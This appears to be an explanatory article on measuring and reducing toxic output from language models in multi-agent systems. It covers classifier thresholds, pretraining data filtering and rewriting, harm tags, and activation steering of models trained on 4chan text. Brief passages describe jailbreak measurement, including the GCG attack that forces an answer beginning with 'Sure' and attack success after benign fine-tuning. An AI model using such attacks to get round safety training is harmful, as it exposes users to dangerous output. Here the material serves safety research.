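# Toxic output from misaligned models and badly curated training data in multi-agent systems

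## What toxic output is, how it is scored, and how models are joined

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots are language models with further training. Developers now often connect several models, so that one writes training examples for another, summarises a long conversation for the others, or answers their posts on a shared message board. Abusive text can enter such a system through the documents the models were trained on, through a single misaligned model, or through the text the models pass to each other.

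Toxic output is generated text that insults, threatens, demeans or expresses hatred. The term is narrower than harmful output, which also includes dangerous advice. For example, a chatbot might politely tell a woman whose partner tracks her phone to delete the tracking app at once. The reply contains no hostile words, but the partner may notice and turn violent. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online support for people in such situations, separated the two by judging the advice in each Reddit thread as a whole and scoring the toxicity of each comment. Misinformation is also distinct from toxicity, since it depends on whether a claim is true. Someone might politely make a false claim about a vaccine and receive an abusive correction.

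Even so, the exact definition varies between studies. Two studies of Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, have a category called "toxic". In *When Agents Talk* (2026) it covers overt harassment and hostility towards people's identity, while *Form Without Function* (2026) also includes insults and demeaning language. A post that only calls another agent an idiot fits the second definition but perhaps not the first, so the two studies' counts are not fully comparable.

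### From a text to a score

Researchers can't read millions of messages, so they use a toxicity classifier, a model that gives a text a score from 0 to 1. In *Detoxify*, Hanu documents a free set of such classifiers. They are trained on online comments, each rated by up to ten people as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. Training starts from an existing language model of modest size, which turns a comment's tokens into a list of numbers. A final layer converts that list into one score per label (toxicity, threat, insult and so on), and training adjusts the whole network until its scores are close to the human ratings. The classifier can then score new text, but it has no information about who is speaking to whom. Hanu warns that it will probably classify a comment containing a swearword as toxic, whatever the tone.

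The best-known classifier is Perspective API, an online service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition is broader than insult, threat and hatred, since a comment can be unreasonable without insulting anybody. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They object in particular to papers that present its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech, which means attacks on people for protected characteristics such as religion.

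Perspective still runs in October 2026, but only for those who already have access. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it handled new requests only until February 2026, will keep the service active until December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with migration. Nobody will be able to rerun old measurements after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Detoxify is the most used open alternative, but it is hardly independent because it was trained on comments and ratings released by Jigsaw.

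### What a threshold does

A text counts as toxic when its score is above a chosen threshold. Many studies use 0.5, but researchers can choose other values. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test of classifiers on German newspaper comments, cites a recommendation of 0.7 to 0.9 for research with Perspective. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which scored about 20 million posts in Hindi, lowered the threshold to 0.2 because toxic posts are rare and a lower threshold catches more of them.

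Researchers also disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, adjusting the raw outputs to match observed frequencies. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues accept neither reading, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, a proportion not found on any real forum.

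By Bayes' rule, the probability that a score implies depends on how common toxic text is. If a score is perfectly calibrated on a set that is half toxic, 0.9 means odds of nine to one that a text is toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) examined a corpus of news comments, 7.6% of which human raters called toxic. At that rate, the odds for a score of 0.9 become 9 × 0.076/0.924, or about 0.74 to one, which is a probability of 43%. A score of 0.5 means a probability of only 7.6%, the same as for a comment picked at random. The calculation assumes that the two collections differ only in their share of toxic texts, which is surely too simple, but it is reason enough to treat 0.5 as a conventional cutoff for counting texts as toxic, and to distrust the reading "more likely toxic than not" wherever toxicity is rare.

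With a percentile threshold, the researcher fixes the share of texts to flag, such as the highest-scoring 5%, and that share determines the cutoff score. In Yue's comparison of classifiers, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model that Yue asked to judge the news comments, assigned the answer "toxic" a probability above one half for 57.0% of them, while the raters judged 7.6% toxic. Flagging only the 7.6% that Qwen rates highest lets a researcher check whether the model and the raters pick out the same comments. However, a percentile threshold cannot detect a change in the total, because it would still flag 5% of messages if every message in a system became more hostile.

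Percentiles also summarize how bad the worst messages are. If 94 of 100 messages score 0.01 and six score 0.9, the average is only 0.06, but the 95th percentile, which is the 95th score in ascending order, is 0.9.

### Two measures from RealToxicityPrompts

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one score per prompt is a poor measure of the model's toxicity. Gehman and colleagues addressed this with a method that later work adopted. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first halves as prompts for five models of the time. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, and Perspective scored them.

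Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. An invented example with three prompts and four continuations each makes the difference plain:

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or more? |
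|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.11 | 0.11 | no |
| C | 0.30, 0.45, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.45 | no |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.62, 0.11 and 0.45, about 0.39. The toxicity probability is one in three, although only one continuation in twelve is toxic. Both measures describe a model's worst behaviour over several attempts.

For GPT-3, the largest of the five models, Gehman and colleagues found an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 0.50 on harmless prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.87. These results are dated because the models had none of the training that turns a language model into an assistant. They are also hard to reproduce because Jigsaw later retrained Perspective without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the prompts,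 about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way.

### How a model learns, and when it is misaligned

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give a higher probability to the token that comes next at each point in a huge corpus. If the corpus contains abuse, the model also learns to continue abusive text. Gehman and colleagues found abuse in web text of the kind that GPT-2 learned from.

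Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which can raise or lower its toxicity. Gehman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic web documents, and its toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Fine-tuning it on toxic documents instead raised the probability to 0.77.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a model into an assistant. It usually includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, training on people's judgements of the model's own answers, and safety training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests.

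Preference optimisation is a common part of post-training that uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the new model from drifting further than the pairs require. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, applied DPO to toxicity. They staged each discussion twice, once with a hostile participant and once without. They then placed both replies in the context of the hostile discussion and treated the reply from the calm version as preferred and the other as rejected.

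A model is misaligned when its behaviour departs broadly from what its developers intended, for instance when it is hostile to users across many topics without being asked to be. A single rude answer does not make a model misaligned. Neither does insulting people because its operator told it to play a bully, since the model is then following instructions. The hostile participant in Wang and colleagues' discussions had been instructed to behave that way. The distinction matters because rewriting the instruction stops instructed hostility but may not fix a misaligned model.

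### How models are joined

Models can be joined at training time, so that the output of one shapes the parameters of another. In the simplest case, a teacher model writes texts and a student model trains on them. A model can also influence a successor by choosing or labelling the successor's training data. Among the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used the classifier Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. They argue that using the same classifier for both jobs hides its mistakes. If it wrongly removes harmless text in some dialect from the corpus, the resulting model handles that dialect badly, and evaluation with the same classifier will not reveal the loss. The effects of such training persist in every later conversation until somebody retrains the model.

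Joining models at run time does not change their parameters. It connects them through the context, which is all the text a model reads before writing its next message. The models are usually agents, meaning language models that have a role, a memory or tools and act over several steps. Wang and colleagues describe each message as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the visible context and the agent's role. Other agents may then see that message, and the next draw depends on it.

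Toxic output can reach other agents by several routes. In a shared transcript, every agent reads the full conversation so far. Long transcripts take a lot of compute to process, so many systems keep a memory summary, a short text that a model rewrites after each turn from the previous summary and the latest message. An agent may also see little more than the message it is replying to. Social networks of agents combine these routes. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) describes Chirper.ai, a platform similar to X on which every user is an agent with a memory of its own past posts. At each step, the platform prompts the agent to choose an action, such as posting, searching for other agents' posts, replying or following.

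Deleting a transcript or a summary removes its influence, but deleting training data does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Once a developer uses the logs of such conversations to train the next model, deleting the logs no longer removes their influence on that model.

### One toxic message among many

Rare events become likely in a system that produces many messages. Suppose each message is toxic with probability p, whatever the other messages contain. A message is clean with probability 1 − p, all n messages are clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one toxic message is therefore

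1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model writes one toxic message in a thousand, p is 0.001. Over 500 messages, the chance of at least one toxic message is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Over 2,000 messages, it is 86%.

The same formula helps in reading the RealToxicityPrompts figures. If all prompts are equally risky, a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 requires only about 2.7% of continuations to be toxic. The share must be higher if the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. The number of continuations also affects comparisons between methods. Gehman and colleagues drew only ten per prompt for a steering method called PPLM, because it was so slow, but 25 for a GPT-2 they had trained further on non-toxic text. On harmless prompts, the toxicity probability was 0.17 for PPLM and 0.23 for the further-trained GPT-2. Over 25 continuations, PPLM's figure could have been as high as 0.37, so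 its lead may come from the smaller number of attempts.

All this assumes that messages do not affect one another, which is false when agents or people read each other's messages. In Yue's news comments, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. The ratio drops to 1.63 when the label comes from a single rater instead of all of them. The topic may explain part of the effect, since a heated article attracts both angry comments and angry replies.

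Wang and colleagues held the topic constant by pairing discussions that had the same opening post and differed only in the instruction given to the agent that responded first. When the other agents could see the full transcript, their average Detoxify score was 0.27 higher in the hostile version.

Suppose, as a made-up example of such dependence, that a message is toxic with probability 0.001 after a clean message and 0.5 after a toxic one. The chance of at least one toxic message in 500 is still 39%, because every message follows a clean one until the first toxic message appears. But a conversation with any toxic message now contains about 2.5 of them on average, compared with 1.3 under independence. The overall rate of toxic messages roughly doubles, to 0.002, and putting that measured rate into the formula would give a 63% chance of at least one toxic message instead of the true 39%.

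Even the 39% figure holds only if messages below the toxicity threshold don't make later messages more toxic. But Wang and colleagues found that a summary scoring well below the threshold can make the next agent's reply more toxic.

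## Filtering and rewriting harmful web text before pretraining

Developers pretrain a model on web pages before it exchanges messages with other agents, and the model learns to continue whatever text those pages contain. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Nobody can read that much, so developers filter it with lists of forbidden sites or words, or with classifiers.

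### What site lists and word lists let through

After their experiments on GPT-2, Gehman and colleagues audited its training text, WebText, which OpenAI had built from about eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to. They also audited OpenWebText, a public imitation of about the same size. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or more to 4.3% of the documents in WebText, or roughly 340,000, and to 2.1% of those in OpenWebText.

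OpenAI had already filtered WebText with a blocklist of offensive and sexually explicit subreddits (Reddit's forums), yet it came out twice as toxic as OpenWebText, its imitation. The blocklist probably did not cause the difference, since the two corpora cover different periods and overlap by only about 29%. Gehman and colleagues used the page addresses recorded in OpenWebText to look up where Reddit users had shared each page, and found that at least 212,000 pages had appeared on subreddits that Reddit has banned or quarantined. They then matched documents across the two corpora and found that, despite the blocklist, GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights.

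Word lists are just as simple to apply. C4, a widely used extract of Common Crawl, was filtered with a public list of swearwords, slurs and sexual terms. Gehman and colleagues applied the same list to GPT-2's output by setting the probability of every listed word to zero. The toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.43, so a model can write a lot of text that Perspective rates as toxic without using a listed word.

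In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimated how much harmful text remains in C4. They had GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer extract that also went through a keyword filter. The table gives the share of pages GPT-4o labelled toxic, and a page can fall into several categories.

| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
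| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The share of toxic pages in C4 is half that in the raw crawl, mostly because C4 has less pornography. The share of hateful and violent pages is no lower. The word list may still have removed some of these pages, because C4's other filters discard many shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else.

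Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared a profanity checker of the kind used to clean the Pile corpus with safety scores from 0 to 5 that GPT-4o-mini had given to web pages. The checker flagged 3% of the pages that scored 1 or more and 9% of those that scored 3 or more. The 3% is weaker evidence against the checker than it seems, because a page can score a point for a casual mention of alcohol. The pages also came from a corpus that had already passed simple filters, so few easy cases were left. The 9% is a more serious failure, because a score of 3 covers stereotypes and insults against social groups.

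Word lists also remove text that they should keep. Mendu and colleagues give the example of a medical article on suicide prevention, which has to use the term "self-harm". Classifiers have this problem too. Gehman and colleagues warned that filtering with Perspective could reduce the amount of text by African American authors, because such classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English.

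### A page about hatred and a hateful page

An encyclopedia article on race riots may contain the same slurs as a page that incites one. Mendu and colleagues therefore use three labels, while most filters use two. They label a page safe if it is unrelated to the harm in question, topical if it reports on, studies or argues against the harm, and toxic if it promotes the harm. Their toxic label covers much more than abuse, including health disinformation and guides to buying drugs. Only their hate and violence category is close to the narrower meaning of toxicity as insults, threats and expressions of hatred.

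In C4, 2.8% of pages discuss hate or violence without promoting it (topical), and 0.3% promote it (toxic). A filter that removed both would discard about nine topical pages for each toxic one.

To build a filter that separates them, Mendu and colleagues first sampled a million Common Crawl pages and used GPT-4o with a deliberately broad prompt to reduce them to about 50,000 candidates. Two in-house experts labelled 491 of these by hand. The team then refined a second GPT-4o prompt until its labels agreed reasonably well with the experts' labels. This prompt produced the figures in the table above. They used about 253,000 of the labelled pages to train HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters that is small enough to run on a large corpus. HarmFormer reads up to 1,024 tokens of a page and gives one of the three labels for each of the five categories.

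Such a filter is usually measured by its precision, the share of flagged pages that deserve the flag, and its recall, the share of deserving pages that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and is low when either is low. HarmFormer's F1 is 0.85 for toxic pages overall and 0.91 for sexual content, but only 0.51 for hate and violence. It misses more than half the hateful or violent pages (recall 0.44), and about four in ten of the pages it flags as hateful or violent are wrongly flagged (precision 0.59). Precision on a real crawl is probably lower, because the test set contained a smaller proportion of safe pages than the web does.

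Many of the errors come from pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. When a news story quotes a politician's slur, the reader has to infer from the surrounding text that the journalist does not share the view. GPT-4o also has trouble with these pages. Its recall for hate and violence, measured against the experts, was 0.61 on a sample of only 43 such pages.

HarmFormer's scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. If GPT-4o finds 61% of the hateful pages that experts would find, and HarmFormer finds 44% of the pages GPT-4o finds, then HarmFormer finds only about 27% of the pages experts would find. This figure is rough because HarmFormer may catch a few pages that GPT-4o missed, but it illustrates how errors build up when one model trains another.

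HarmFormer did better on an outside test, a public set of short texts that OpenAI released for content moderation. Its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for Perspective. It is a better filter than the older tools, but it is weak at detecting hatred in particular.

Mendu and colleagues left training a language model on the filtered text for later work, so their results do not show whether removing the toxic pages would have produced a better model. They tested six existing base models, which had no assistant training, by having them continue 10,376 snippets from web pages. GPT-4o labelled 9.6% of the results toxic when the snippet was safe and 76% when it was toxic. The second figure is inflated because GPT-4o judged the snippet and the continuation together, so a result could be labelled toxic because of the snippet alone.

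### Rewriting unsafe pages

Maini and colleagues trained models on differently treated versions of a corpus and found that simply deleting unsafe pages made the result slightly worse. They propose instead having a language model rewrite those pages to explain the danger.

Every page first receives a safety score from 0 to 5. Mild profanity scores 1, minor personal insults 2, insults against social groups 3, slurs 4, and hate speech or violent threats 5. Unprofessional medical or financial advice also counts toward the score. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages. Two cheaper scorers, Qwen2.5-7B with the same instructions and a small classifier trained on labelled examples, rated the full corpus, and each page received the higher of their two scores.

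Pages that score 0 stay as they are. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rewrites those that score 1 to 3. Its instructions are to keep the ideas, explain why the subject is sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even out of context. The format varies at random among a dozen options, including a podcast, a textbook chapter and a conversation between friends. In one example, a web page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. The opening of the conversation omits the city, the year and the number of victims given in the original. This step produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text.

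The worst pages, with scores of 4 or 5, become dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. Llama then turns these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson, in the style of an educational website.

Maini and colleagues also tried harm tags, inserting a special marker at random points in unsafe passages so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful text. As the model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step, discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, and chooses the most likely of the rest.

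The test models were small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and all received the same kind of post-training, including safety training. Afterwards, nearly all of them refused harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, and repeated the requests. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests with which a model complies) after the mathematics training, along with the average over nine capability tests and the score on one of them, TriviaQA. From the third row down, each row adds something to the row above.

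| Pretraining text | Attack success | Capability average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given | not given |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| Plus harm tags | about 8% | not given | not given |

The most surprising figure is 43.8%. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. Experiments that deliberately add toxic forum posts to pretraining are based on the same idea. The explanation is plausible, but the gap to raw text is only five percentage points, and a second training run with a different random seed might shrink it. The drop from 43.8% to 20.0% is much harder to attribute to chance.

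Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, the refusal dialogues by 8.5 and the moral lessons by 5.1. These figures don't support Maini and colleagues' claim that the moral lessons produced the largest gain. However, the lessons were added last, when there was less room for improvement, and their effect without the other material is unknown. The refusal dialogues also have an advantage because they train the model to do exactly what the test measures.

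Attack success also doesn't measure toxicity. The requests cover malware and weapons as well as abuse, and a polite explanation of how to commit fraud counts as a successful attack. Some failures are abusive. In one that Maini and colleagues print, an ordinary model of the same size designs a campaign to ridicule overweight people. But the table doesn't measure how much less often the treated models would insult somebody without being asked.

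The capability tests are too hard for such small models to show whether the safety training reduced capability. Maini and colleagues conclude that it did not, because the average scores barely changed. But on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the models scored between 27% and 29%, when guessing among four answers gives 25%, so they had little ability to lose. TriviaQA is more informative because guessing hardly helps, and there the treated models lost about two points. Rewriting could explain this loss if it drops some names and dates, though a difference of this size may also be noise.

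### Errors of the scoring and rewriting models

Filtering and rewriting rely on a pipeline of models, whose mistakes end up in the corpus. Maini and colleagues tried several scorers before choosing theirs. Llama 3.1-8B gave 4 points to an article about motorised sunglasses, apparently because the article opened with a joke about the sun as a glowing ball that sends out radiation. Its stated reason was a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". A small Qwen model flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens for illegal activity.

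The team chose other models for the scoring but rewrote the corpus with the Llama model that had misread the joke. Although rewriting is a different task from scoring, it still requires judging what in a text is sensitive, and a model with poor judgement will add warnings where none belong.

The final pair of scorers finds about 95% of the pages to which GPT-4o-mini gives at least 1 point. The other 5% enter the corpus as safe text. With recall this high, the scorers also mark many harmless pages as unsafe, so Llama rewrites pages that needed no rewriting. To check the results, Maini and colleagues counted phrases from a long list of harmful expressions and found far fewer in the rewritten text. This count can't detect factual errors, such as an invented date, or any trait of the rewriting model that a student model can learn from clean-looking text.

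### When to introduce the rewritten text

Harm tags work much better when introduced in pretraining than afterwards. Maini and colleagues found an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics training when they introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, compared with 8% when they introduced them in pretraining. It remains a question how early in pretraining the treatment has to begin.

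Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens each. They added the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe pages. They ran the series once with harm tags and once without.

The two extremes match settings that Maini and colleagues had measured. Their rates after the mathematics training were 43.8% with safe pages only, 20.0% with treatment from the start but no tags, and about 8% with treatment from the start and tags. Sam and colleagues tested starting points in between and found that the best one depends on how the model generates its answers. Attack success after the mathematics training was lowest when treatment began after 20% of the tokens for ordinary sampling, but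 when it began immediately for SafeBeam. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the link between the marker and harmful text, and an early start gives the model more time to learn that link.

Before the mathematics training, starting in the middle, at 20% or 60%, worked best under ordinary sampling. Training only on safe pages produced the least safe base model, consistent with the earlier result.

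Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe pages using the models' internal activations. It worked best on models treated with harm tags from the start. These models were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests with ordinary sampling, but they refused a few more of them with SafeBeam.

One test, using an automated attack called GCG, contradicts the general advice to start early. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". With SafeBeam, the models treated from 20% or 60% resisted this attack much better than those treated from the start. With ordinary sampling, the timing made no noticeable difference.

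Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their design mixes timing with quantity. A model treated from the start can encounter the new material throughout all 600 billion tokens, while one treated from 60% onward has only 240 billion. The advantage of an immediate start with SafeBeam may therefore come from more exposure rather than earlier exposure. Quantity can't explain the result for ordinary sampling, where the models that started at 20% did better with less exposure. Separating the two effects would require giving each model the same amount of rewritten text at different times. Repeating the pretraining would also help, since each setting appears to rest on a single run that took about a week on 32 processors.

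Developers can most safely conclude that adding the treated text at some point works better than training on safe pages alone. The choice between 0% and 20% is much less certain.

### What Reflection filtered for Beam

Commercial models train on far more text than these experiments used. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as in the timing study. Reflection says it filtered harmful content and personal information out of this text before training.

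Reflection gives much more detail about filtering for quality. It started from 245 billion web pages, and removing exact duplicates left 97 billion. It then sorted the documents into mathematics, code, science, other English text and other languages, with separate filters for each. It did this because the MassiveWeb filters, a standard set of rules for web text, would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the technical web data it decided to keep. These rules don't target abuse, but the result shows the danger of applying a threshold that works for ordinary prose to other kinds of text. A toxicity filter applied to an unfamiliar dialect carries a similar risk.

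Reflection also measures what a filter costs. It has a model judge the quality of sample pages from 0 to 4 and calculates

efficiency = (average score of the text kept − average score of all the text) / share of tokens removed.

If a filter removes 10% of the tokens and the average rises from 2.0 to 2.1, its efficiency is 1. Random deletion has an expected efficiency of zero. A developer could calculate the same figure for toxicity to see how much hateful text a filter removes per billion tokens it discards.

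In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Beam had also gone through extensive safety training after pretraining, so these figures don't show how much the filter contributed. The mathematics test would be more informative, since the small models also refused almost everything until someone fine-tuned them. Beam's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run the test on it.

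## Adding 4chan text to pretraining on purpose

Filtering toxic text out of a corpus has drawbacks. Some researchers argue that developers who plan to post-train a model should keep such text, or even add more. The main evidence is an experiment with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content.

### The cost of toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4. They started from a version without the usual word-list filter and removed documents with Perspective toxicity scores above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents. They fine-tuned each model for the task before testing how well it recognised toxic text or answered questions on unrelated subjects.

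The table shows the percentage change compared with a model trained on all the documents. Toxic generation combines three tests of how often a model continues a prompt with text that Perspective rates as toxic, so a negative number there is an improvement.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic generation | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
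| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halves toxic generation but makes the model worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions. Longpre and colleagues note that having less text to learn from may explain the weaker answers, but it can't explain all of it, since the inverse filter removes more text than the 0.9 filter and yet improves the answers. The documents with high toxicity scores were also longer and better written on average, so a toxicity filter discards some good prose. Each model was trained only once, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

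*A Pretrainer's Guide* doesn't control for the amount of text, but *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) does, using much smaller models. Toxic or hateful sentences made up 3.39% of its training corpus. Removing them slightly reduced performance and substantially reduced bias. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced performance just as much but had less effect on bias. In that experiment, at least, the loss of performance seems to come from the smaller corpus.

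### Entangled concepts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) considered pretraining and post-training together in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They hypothesized that when a model is trained on little toxic text, its representation of toxicity is entangled with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity would damage those concepts too. Training on more toxic text should make the representation more distinct, so that post-training can suppress toxicity with less damage.

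The hypothesis relies on a geometric picture of how a model represents concepts. At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving the activations along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept in the model's output. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so moving along one also changes others.

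Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where v_i is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of concept i. The product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Entanglement is therefore 0 if a direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 if it lies on the same line as another one. The absolute value is there because two opposite directions are just as hard to change separately as two identical ones.

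For example, three directions in a plane can be spread evenly, with 60 degrees between the lines, so that each has an entanglement of 0.5. Or two can nearly coincide while the third is perpendicular to both, which gives the third an entanglement near 0 and the other two near 1. So a model can represent one concept very distinctly at the expense of others.

With N directions in M dimensions, and N larger than M, the highest entanglement is at least

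√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)).

This is known as the Welch bound. For 12 directions in 4 dimensions, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a toy model of this size. They generated data from three rules, each of which cycles through the same four symbols in its own order. Each rule produces four sequences, one for each starting symbol, for 12 features in total. The model was a small transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with only four activation dimensions. They made one rule rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained the model ten times on each dataset.

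When the rule was very rare, its sequences were more entangled than the others. As the rule became more common, their entanglement fell toward the others' average of about 0.8. That average is far above the minimum of 0.43, so lack of space isn't the only reason the features overlap. The toy experiment supports the claim that rare patterns get less distinct representations, but it doesn't test whether suppressing a rare pattern does more damage, which is the question that matters for toxicity.

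### Models trained on C4 and 4chan

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, increasing their share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. The total ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, which puts the highest share closer to 22%. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

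Keeping the amount of C4 constant ensures that no model does worse because it saw less ordinary text, but models with more 4chan text also train on more text overall. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the models' MMLU scores after the same number of training tokens. Accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. None of these scores is far above guessing. Across eight other tests, the average stayed at 51% or 52%. The 4chan text probably did little harm to these abilities, and may not have improved them either.

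The models became steadily better at recognising toxicity in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups. This agrees with the results for the inverse filter.

Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to tell toxic from harmless statements using only a model's activations. They trained one for each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the model with none. But the 4chan model had more heads with especially accurate probes, which matters because the steering method described below uses only the best heads.

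They also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 as toxic for the C4 model and about 11 for the 4chan model. Both lists are mostly word fragments, and both include names or slurs for groups of people, such as "Jew" and "Jews" in the 4chan model's list. Steering away from such a direction might lower a model's toxicity score partly by making it avoid mentioning a group at all, which would not make it any less hostile.

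### Toxicity before and after steering

Inference-time intervention changes a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its parameters. It finds the direction in each attention head that best separates toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations of selected heads towards the harmless side at every token. Its inventors, including Li, originally used it to make models more truthful. Here, Li and colleagues applied it to 30 of the model's 384 heads at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

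They compared steering with three more common methods: supervised fine-tuning on general examples of good answers, DPO, and prompting, which adds an instruction to be respectful before the text. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one whose training data included 10% 4chan text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so an increase indicates damage to its general abilities.

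| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
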